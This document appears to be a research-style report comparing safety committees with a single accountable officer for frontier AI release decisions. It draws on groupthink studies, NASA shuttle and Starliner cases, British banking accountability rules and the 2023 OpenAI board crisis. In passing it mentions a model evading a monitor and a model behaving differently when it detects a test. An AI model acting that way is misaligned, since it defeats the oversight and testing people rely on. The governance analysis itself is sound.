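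A company could measure its reviewers' ability by training some models to have a dangerous capability, mixing their test reports with those of harmless models, and asking each reviewer for a verdict before any discussion. The results would replace the invented 0.8 and 0.1 with measured values and show how often reviewers are wrong about the same cases. But they would cover only dangers the company already knew how to build.

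## When do committees silence doubts?

A committee can act on a danger that one member notices only if that member mentions it and the others listen. The best-known explanation of why this may not happen is groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive group to put agreement ahead of examining the evidence. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory in 1971. Its experimental support is weaker than its fame suggests, although its claims about leaders have held up fairly well.

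### Janis's theory and its evidence

Janis built the theory from four American failures: the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs invasion, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

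Irving Janis thought the most important condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members like one another and want to belong. He thought the risk was higher if the group had little contact with outsiders, lacked a methodical way of deciding, consisted of like-minded people, or had a leader who promoted one option. In his view, stress and low self-esteem also increased the risk.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some act as "mindguards" and shield the group from unwelcome information.

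Ramon Aldag, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that Janis relied on case studies and did not discuss experiments. This is a serious weakness because Janis knew how each case had ended before he looked for symptoms of groupthink. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) links the theory's popularity to its comprehensible explanations of famous fiascoes, but those explanations could be easy to understand and still be wrong.

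Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little support for the role of cohesion. Mullen and colleagues analyzed nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. According to a reanalysis of the Cuban missile crisis that Esser describes, Kennedy's advisers first agreed hastily on a military response and then considered carefully what form it should take. The group was cohesive both times, so cohesion can't explain the difference.

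Leadership matters more. In several of the experiments, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. In one, groups whose leader stated a preferred solution early tended to accept it, even though members agreed with it less in private. A secret ballot might have helped those groups, but it wouldn't help a group whose members had persuaded one another.

Cohesion may still do harm when members feel threatened. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues told some groups that a video of their discussion would appear in training classes if they performed badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but did better if they had a ready excuse for failure. In *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, Turner and Pratkanis (1994) attribute this to members protecting the group's image.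 A safety committee that critics have just attacked in public might have the same problem.

Groupthink theory as a whole remains largely untested. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found adequate tests of only a few of its 24 variables. An AI company therefore has more reason to worry about a chair who announces a view early than about committee members who get on well.

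### What only one member knows

Groups can also miss a danger when no one feels pressure to keep quiet. They tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, in which the full set of facts favours one option but the facts each member holds favour another.

Suppose three committee members are deciding whether to release a model. All three know the same three reasons for release. There are also six equally weighty reasons for delay, but each member knows only a different two of them. Each member therefore knows three reasons for release and two for delay, so a quick vote is unanimous for release. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have counted six reasons for delay and three for release.

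Discussion may not correct this, because widely known facts are more likely to come up. If each member has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 20% chance. On average, each member hears fewer than one of the four drawbacks they didn't already know, and still counts more reasons for release than against.

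Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the facts. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. Only about 18% did when the experimenters divided that candidate's good points among the members, although each group still had all the facts between them.

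In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more shared than unshared information, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members* links such failures to groups' tendency to stick with whatever most members preferred before the discussion.

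These experiments are designed to make the first impression wrong, which presumably happens less often in real committees. Still, the evidence for this finding is much stronger than the evidence for groupthink. The finding also applies worryingly well to AI companies, where the person who tested a model's biological knowledge and the person who watched it evade a monitor may each think they have found an isolated oddity.

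### Challenger, 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder.

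Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the data were not totally conclusive but showed things "going in the wrong direction". NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center found Thiokol's recommendation unacceptable and asked for a reassessment. Thiokol's staff then left the conference call to confer among themselves.

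The engineer Roger Boisjoly described what followed in an account on the Online Ethics Center's website. He and his colleague Arnie Thompson kept arguing until the managers' cold stares convinced them it was useless. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. He then told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

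The people who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it in writing, or that its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Mason probably deserves more of the blame than group decision-making does. He led the private discussion, made his preference obvious and left the decision to the managers. The committee at the top never heard the engineers' doubts, so it can't have silenced them. An accountable officer in its place would have received the same recommendation to launch, with no sign that the engineers disagreed. OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap, since the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) doesn't have to tell the chief executive about a minority view.

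It is less clear that this was groupthink. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements in the commission's report and found that twice as many fitted the theory as contradicted it. But the commission was explaining a disaster, so its report was bound to contain plenty of evidence of bad decision-making. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, puts more weight on the years before the launch, when engineers and managers gradually came to treat O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it.

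### Columbia, 2003

The managers of the space shuttle Columbia's last flight had more than two weeks to listen to their engineers' concerns. A piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing shortly after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers assessing the damage couldn't tell from the launch film how bad it was, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had made three requests for images, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked other managers whether there was an official requirement for the images. When she found none, she ended the effort without consulting the engineers who were assessing the damage. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and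 its crew of seven died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, but they couldn't do that without the images they had requested.

Both the chair and the committee failed here. Ham had told the team early in the flight that there wasn't much anyone could do about foam damage, which discouraged further questions. She also stopped the search for images. But no other member insisted on seeing the engineers' analysis, and the team met only five times during the 16-day flight, although NASA's rules called for daily meetings. A sole officer who shared Ham's view of foam could have made the same mistake.

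### An independent voice and a route for dissent

After the Columbia accident, NASA created technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. These specialists work alongside a programme but get their funding from outside it, so its manager can't cut their budget for raising a problem. The programme also can't waive a technical requirement in their field without their agreement.

NASA also set up a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or appeal. In an appeal, the two sides jointly write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go all the way to NASA's administrator.

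The new arrangement had an early test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he had heard the objection directly from the people who held it.

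### Starliner, 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule gave the system a harder test. It carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached. The crew recovered four of them and docked, but NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in the same capsule. In September it brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

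NASA appears to have been right to return the spacecraft without its crew. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, another thruster failed during the return, and a crew on board would have died if its one remaining backup had failed too.

NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, also praised the process at first. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the panel wrote that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice". It also thought that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe instead of making dissenters prove that it wasn't. But it criticised some confusion over whether NASA or Boeing had the authority to make key decisions.

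NASA's own investigators reached a much harsher conclusion after 66 interviews. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces their finding that the technical authorities felt others had undervalued or ignored their input. People believed the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother?" Some interviewees also thought the chair of the mission management team and other managers were still thinking as they had in the shuttle era, when a crew usually had no other way home.

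Staff had trouble getting disagreements resolved. Managers dismissed some questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope" without making sure anyone answered them, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*. One official told investigators that there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution", Joey Roulette of Reuters reported. NASA also did not declare a mishap during the Starliner flight. Declaring one would have put its safety office in charge of the investigation. Charlie Precourt, a member of the safety panel, said the lack of a declaration left decision-making authority unclear for too long (*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*).

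The two accounts may partly describe different things. The panel watched formal reviews and spoke to senior leaders, while the investigators also interviewed line engineers about the tense meetings early in the flight. The complaints came from several groups, and there is little reason to dismiss them, although interviewees could have misremembered or held grudges.

Senior managers eventually intervened to get the additional analysis, so the independent specialists had more influence than the engineers had in 1986 and 2003. NASA also had the SpaceX capsule as a backup, which made caution much easier. The Starliner case therefore suggests that a formal route for dissent can help even when meetings go badly, but it can't show that the route would work when a no-go decision is harder to make. By February 2026 the safety panel was listing technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges.

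### Which remedies work?

Committees often try to prevent false agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. This is probably better than nothing. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with ordinary expert advice.

A person who really disagrees seems to help a group more than an assigned devil's advocate does. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two, and the groups with real dissenters came up with more and better solutions. Members can discount a devil's advocate as someone doing a job, and may even feel that having one proves they have been thorough.

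Dissent can be useful even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three hidden profiles, which are problems that members can solve only by pooling what each of them knows. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even if nobody initially preferred the right option, mostly because they discussed the problem more intensely. This gives an AI company a reason to appoint people who already disagree about a model's danger, and to keep them when they continue to object.

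Having members write down their views before a meeting can preserve doubts they might otherwise drop. However, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. A safety committee should therefore circulate each member's evidence first and keep their go or no-go verdicts sealed until after the discussion. It should also tell members who is an expert on what, because experiments by Stasser and colleagues found that groups whose members know this discuss more of the information that only some of them had beforehand.

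The experiments on directive leaders support having the chair speak last. Few of them isolate the effect of when the leader speaks, since directive leaders often discouraged discussion in other ways too. But the rule is easy to follow and has almost no downside. It won't help much if everyone already knows what the chair wants, as the Starliner staff thought they did.

A sole officer needs these precautions as much as a chair does. Staff may soften a warning to someone who controls their promotion, and there may be no other decision-maker present to ask what they left out. The officer could read the specialists' written evidence before revealing a preference, and speak directly to the person with the strongest objection. In 2006, Griffin heard the objections directly from the two people who opposed the launch.

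## Does making one person answerable change decisions?

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), a group of British MPs and peers, complained that top bankers had dodged accountability for failures "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It wanted the law to make named people responsible for a bank's important duties, as British law has done since 2016. Many bankers now report that they take more care over decisions and document them better, but there is much less evidence that the decisions have improved.

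### How the British rules work

Two regulators apply the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. Candidates for senior posts, such as chief executive or head of finance, need approval from at least one of them.

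The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities that a bank must allocate among its senior managers, such as the bank's culture, its treatment of whistleblowers and its outsourcing. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, counts 21 and writes that each should go to one individual. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank draws up a map of how all the duties fit together. When something goes wrong, the regulator can look up the responsible person instead of reconstructing who was at which meeting.

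Senior managers at a bank must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules. They can delegate, but must take reasonable steps to delegate properly. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that a competent person in the same post would have done more. A manager who took reasonable steps has a defence even if the result was a disaster.

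The commission had proposed a harsher rule, under which executives would be liable for wrongdoing in their area even if they had no specific knowledge of it. In *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability*, Kay (2015) criticised the government for accepting this proposal and then retreating. According to Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law*, the government had also planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted properly, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Parliament did keep a new crime of recklessly managing a bank that then fails, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

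British bank boards kept their collective responsibility, and the people who chair a bank's board and its risk, audit and pay committees are senior managers themselves. The British experience therefore shows what happens when the law makes named people accountable in an organisation that already has committees, not how an accountable officer compares with a committee.

### What bankers report and what the records contain

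The most quoted evidence comes from the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Of the 117 senior managers and 119 firms that answered its survey, 94% of the managers and 96% of the firms thought the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour.

The respondents were describing their own industry to the regulator that supervises them. The PRA conceded this and advised some caution. This problem matters more than the sample size, which Reid criticized in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* because it covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 or so firms. Reid's objection is fairly weak, since a small sample can be accurate if it is representative. Other early reviews also relied on the industry's account of itself. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* used interviews that the regulator didn't check against documents. The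 banks' trade association surveyed 60 senior managers and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, is a better source because it surveyed bank staff about their bosses, and staff have less reason than their managers to praise the regime. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66%. But the survey had no comparison group and covered a wider range of staff over time, so something other than the regime could explain part of the rise.

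More objective measures are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, as one would hope if managers answered for failures. But the pay rules were older than the regime, and the PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had any additional effect. Firms must also notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 such notices about senior managers, from firms with a total of roughly 7,850 senior posts.

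Academic researchers have mostly relied on interviews too. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Several said that decisions had become more conscientious and that records showed more clearly how managers had reached them. Others described colleagues who "lawyer up" or avoid risk for fear of personal liability.

*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) examines a similar regime that Australia introduced in 2018. It combines a survey with 41 interviews in 15 organisations and finds that the regime made executives feel more accountable and manage risks more diligently. The researchers also questioned people who reported to these executives, which makes the finding more credible. But the finding is about diligence, and a diligent executive can still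 make the wrong decision.

Britain introduced its rules in stages, which would allow a stronger test. The rules took effect for banks in March 2016, for insurers in December 2018 and for most other financial firms a year later. A researcher could check whether rule-breaking fell in each group after the rules took effect, relative to the groups not yet covered. The comparison would be somewhat less clear for insurers, because they already had a similar but narrower regime.

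### Few penalties

The regulators have penalised very few senior managers. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving at least one senior manager (FCA, 2020). City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* (2024) reports 68 since 2017, two of which had led to final notices, which impose penalties. Later FCA figures show that, of the investigations it closed from January 2022 into 2024, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action.

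Those odds could weaken the threat of a fine. Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer would lose a £200,000 bonus by refusing a profitable project and would risk a £1 million fine by approving it carelessly. If only 2 in 30 careless officers ever paid, the expected fine would be about £67,000, a third of the bonus. (Most of the 28 managers may have done nothing wrong.) An officer might still fear the investigation itself. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) reports that FCA investigations closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted 62 months on average.

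Hickman thinks weak enforcement is wasting a potentially effective regime, but allows that there may be few cases because the regime prevents misconduct. The people Hickman and Brener interviewed disagreed about this. The number of penalties can't settle the question, because that number depends on how often managers misbehave, how often the regulator finds out and how willing it is to act. The regulator was opening more cases in 2025. Ashurst counted seven new investigations into senior managers in nine months, three of them into chief executives, though it suspected that they worked at smaller firms.

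The best-known penalties have little to do with judging risk. Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, received a fine for trying to identify a whistleblower, and later a second fine and a ban over misleading statements to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a wider trend of cases about failures to disclose information. It is easier to prove that a manager hid a fact than to prove poor judgement.

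One case resembles a go or no-go decision. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready. The PRA didn't have to show that he knew the system would fail. An AI executive who approves a release based on someone else's test report is in a similar position, except that no regulator can impose this kind of fine.

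### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government began consulting on cuts to the regime in July 2025. It wants to halve the administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. According to its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government will remove detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from legislation, and the regulators will set their own. Firms will be able to fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers have warned that this could let in people the regulator would have rejected, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

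The deepest cuts are to the certification half of the regime, which requires firms to check every year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates this would save £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The bill that would make the legal changes had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November.

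Many firms told the government that the certificates had become a formality, but most wanted to keep senior managers accountable, so this should not be read as a rejection of named responsibility. But the statements of responsibilities let a regulator identify the right person, so much depends on what regulators replace them with.

### The Qualified Person

Releasing a medicine for sale is a purer example of a decision made by one person. Since 1975, European law has required a drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, an experienced specialist with a degree in pharmacy, medicine or a related science. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the terms of the medicine's approval. The Qualified Person can rely on colleagues' tests but remains answerable for the certification. National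 authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

American factories release medicines without a Qualified Person. Under US rules, a quality control unit, which may be a whole department, approves or rejects each batch. Since 2019 the EU and the US have accepted each other's factory inspections for most human medicines, so neither side seems to regard the other's system as unsafe. This is only indirect evidence, because both systems also depend on inspectors and detailed manufacturing standards. Still, if a personal signature made medicines much safer, the two sides would have found it harder to trust each other.

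The Qualified Person also answers a narrower question than an AI company's decision-maker does. A regulator has already decided that the medicine's benefits justify its risks. The Qualified Person certifies that each batch matches what the regulator approved, usually by comparing measurements with written limits. If the Qualified Person refuses a batch, the company loses that batch, and the next one may be ready within weeks. An officer who refuses to release a frontier model has to judge how much risk is acceptable, often without a numerical limit, and may delay the company's main product.

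### The accountable executive in aviation

Airlines must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and reducing them before they cause an accident. International standards require one identifiable person, the accountable executive, to be responsible for making it work.

Under US rules, the accountable executive must have final authority over the operations that the company's certificate covers, and must control the money and staff needed to carry them out. An airline therefore can't satisfy the rule by giving the title to a safety manager who has to ask someone else for a budget. The title usually goes to the chief executive or someone close to that level.

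Pilots and dispatchers clear each flight, while the accountable executive answers for whether they have the training, time and equipment to do it safely. The effect of naming this executive is hard to isolate because companies adopted the role together with hazard reporting, audits and training, and any improvement in safety could have come from those.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

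Psychologists have studied accountability more directly than regulators have. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychologists' experiments and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. People do best if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and if that audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

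People tend to move towards the view of the person they answer to, if they know it. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments to defend what they did. A safety officer who reports to a chief executive with a launch date to meet may therefore lean towards launching, and one who learns only after the release that somebody will review it may defend the decision rather than reassess it.

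The effect of accountability also depends on whether people must justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or are judged only on the result (outcome accountability). In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students chose a product to support with extra marketing money, learned that it had done badly, and then divided a further sum. Students who expected to be judged on their results put more of the new money into the failing product than those who expected to explain their reasoning. Lerner and Tetlock found more widely that process accountability tends to improve judgement, while outcome accountability tends to make people defensive.

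Later experiments complicate this advice. Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that process accountability helped people with tasks in which they could add up separate clues, but gave no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Judging an AI model is often the second kind of task. A strong capability may be acceptable behind strong safeguards, and weak safeguards may be acceptable on a weak model, but a strong capability behind weak safeguards could be disastrous. An officer who checks each item on a list separately might miss that combination.

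In a larger experiment, Welton Chang and colleagues (Tetlock among them) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy (outcome accountability) did better than those who answered for their methods (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. But the forecasters who answered for their methods shared more useful knowledge with others.

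Forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they soon found out whether they had been right. An AI officer judging catastrophic risk would almost never find out, and so would learn very little from outcomes. A company could partly solve this by asking the officer to predict smaller and more frequent events. Before each release, for instance, the officer might estimate how long outside testers will take to get past the filter, and after several releases the board could compare the estimates with the results. For catastrophic risk itself, the company can only examine how the officer reached the decision. The British duty to take reasonable steps works in much the same way, because a disaster may prompt the investigation but the case is decided on what the manager did.

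### Scapegoats, caution and paperwork

A company could use a named officer as a scapegoat. In the delegation experiments described earlier, people readily shifted blame to whoever made the final choice. TSB's board had collectively approved the move to the new system, yet Abarca was the only individual to pay a fine. He may well have deserved it, since outsourcing was among his responsibilities, and TSB itself paid £48.65 million. But a company that escaped such a large penalty by blaming an executive would have little reason to fix anything. Penalties for the officer therefore work better when the company is penalised too.

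Fear of blame could also put good people off the job. Financier Worldwide's *Promoting individual responsibility in banking and the potential for conflicts* reports that at least two non-executive directors of HSBC threatened to resign over the criminal offence before the British regime began. The worry that people would be put off seems to have been mostly unfounded. Hickman and Brener found a general view that the regime had done little harm to recruitment, and no support for stories of candidates demanding "danger money". But several firms told the UK government that the rules deter candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. That may matter for AI, because most of the leading Western developers are American.

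Excessive caution is harder to assess. When a nervous bank manager refuses a loan, someone loses out, and enough refusals can slow an economy. At an AI company, a missed danger may do so much more harm than a false alarm that some extra caution would be welcome. But people who fear blame avoid whatever would look bad afterwards, which may not be what is most dangerous. An officer might block an unusual but fairly safe model and approve a riskier one because competitors have already released something like it.

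The better records that bankers describe are a good sign only if managers write them to help make the decision. An officer who wants protection can commission a favourable legal opinion, list every risk as "considered" and leave out informal disagreements. Recording objections before the decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would make this harder. Reviewers can also check whether objections ever changed the outcome. If years of careful records show no such case, the officer probably kept them for legal protection.

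The worst arrangement is to give someone responsibility for safety without the power to carry it out. A safety officer who can't delay a launch, see the raw test results or hire a second testing team can only take the blame. The aviation rule addresses this by including control of money and staff in the definition of the job. The European Code of Practice for AI is milder and calls for companies to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

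### What AI developers could borrow

AI companies name a person responsible for risk decisions but have adopted little else from British banking's accountability rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve risk decisions, and OpenAI's framework assigns them to the chief executive, but both companies wrote these rules themselves, and no regulator vetted either person for the role. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the European AI Act allows much larger ones, but the company pays them. An AI executive who carelessly approved a dangerous release could lose the job or face a lawsuit, but there is no personal penalty like those in British banking.

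In Britain, naming a responsible person may have had most of its effect through routine supervision. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. When they find a problem at a bank, they increasingly ask which senior manager will fix it, and they can follow up with that manager later. No supervisor has comparable personal powers over an AI company's officer. The EU's AI Office could begin asking the companies it oversees who will fix a given problem, without waiting for a law that punishes individuals.

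A duty to take reasonable steps would be hard to apply to frontier AI. A regulator can compare a bank manager's conduct with decades of ordinary practice, but AI companies have no settled practice, so an officer could defend almost any release as consistent with a vague framework.

The same problem has begun to appear in banking, where firms use AI systems that act with little human involvement. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises a review of AI in retail finance, published in July, which found that the rules work less well as these systems become more autonomous. It may be clear who is accountable for a system that humans only monitor, but that person will struggle to show that they had meaningful control over it. The officer at an AI developer faces a more extreme version of this problem, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

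A developer could still adopt the easiest part of the British system immediately by publishing a statement of responsibilities that names one person for each decision on further training, internal use, release and emergency withdrawal. If the chief executive delegates a decision, as OpenAI's rules allow, the statement would name the delegate, and the chief executive would remain answerable for choosing and supervising that person.

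An AI company could also create a personal penalty by contract. Australian banks must defer part of their executives' bonuses and can cancel the deferred part if things go wrong. Sheedy points out in *Before the horse has bolted* that directors of other organisations are free to do the same. An AI company could hold back some of the officer's shares for several years and cancel them if an independent review found that the officer had ignored evidence or misled the board. The review should cover refusals as well as releases, and the officer should keep the shares after a bad outcome if the process was sound. The remaining shares would still give the officer a reason to favour a release, since they would probably be worth more if the model sold well.

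## What can go wrong when the decision depends on one person?

Key-person risk is the risk of harm to an organisation that depends on one person, who may leave, err or fall under someone else's control. Deferred shares and a duty to explain may make an officer more careful, but they do not help when the officer resigns, and they may not deter someone determined to abuse the job. A committee protects a company well against absence, but less well against pressure and private interest. How well it protects against deliberate abuse depends heavily on who chose its members.

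### Absence and departure

OpenAI's Preparedness team lost two heads in less than a year. The company reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to work on healthcare, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI didn't announce Mądry's move, and Candela's became public weeks later through a LinkedIn post. A former senior employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, reassigning him removed most of the influence safety staff had.

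OpenAI then moved all its safety governance to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A committee solves much of this problem because when one member leaves, the others still remember why they turned a model down and what evidence they were waiting for.

An officer with a deputy can cover short absences almost as well as a committee can. If each senior person is out of reach 10% of the time, independently of the others, the officer and deputy are both unavailable 1% of the time. A committee of five that needs three members present can't meet 0.9% of the time.

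Companies can fill the top job quickly. On 12 November 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive and director with immediate effect, and its finance chief became interim chief executive. The shares fell 12% to 14% at the opening but were only about 4% down by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). But an interim chief executive at an AI company might inherit a half-finished risk assessment and not know which of its authors to trust. A deputy who had sat in on the reviews would be better placed to judge.

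### Five days at OpenAI

Sometimes a board can't make the decision-maker leave. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The directors had thought hard about removing Altman but seem to have been much less prepared for what came next. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and his memo ran to 52 pages, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the interim chief executive they appointed, began trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened in a letter to resign and follow Altman to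 Microsoft. These figures come from *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg interview with Murati by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

Murati had raised concerns about Altman with the board, yet she was the first to sign the letter, and Sutskever also signed. Altman returned on 22 November, five days after his removal. Most of the directors who had fired him later left the board, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

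The people involved still disagree about whether the removal was justified. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that it concerned Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle the matter. But Sutskever and Murati, who had both complained about Altman, each said they wanted him back because they thought the company might not survive without him.

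OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but they couldn't keep him out once the staff were ready to leave. As a test of whether a board can replace the person who makes the final decision, this was a clear failure. If OpenAI's current rules had applied, the authority to release a model would have passed from Altman to Murati, then to Shear and back to Altman within five days. A safety committee with that authority wouldn't have prevented the revolt, but it could have kept the same members throughout.

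The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about a safety officer with a narrower job. The employees who threatened to resign en masse were defending a co-founder who ran the whole company and raised its money, and they would hardly have done the same for a chief risk officer. A board can therefore probably replace the person who decides on releases more easily if that person isn't also the chief executive.

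### Errors that nobody corrects

A sole officer's mistakes take effect directly, whereas a committee can outvote a member who is wrong. If this matters in practice, companies with dominant leaders should have more extreme results, both good and bad. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested this on 336 large American companies, using data from 1992 to 1999.

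Adams and colleagues measured a chief executive's power by whether the chief executive had founded the company and whether any other manager sat on the board. They also checked whether the chief executive was both chairman and president, or was chairman of a company with no separate president or chief operating officer. For each company, they calculated the average monthly difference between its share returns and the returns predicted from movements in the whole market. The standard deviation of these averages was 1.4 percentage points among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives and 0.7 among the fifth with the least powerful.

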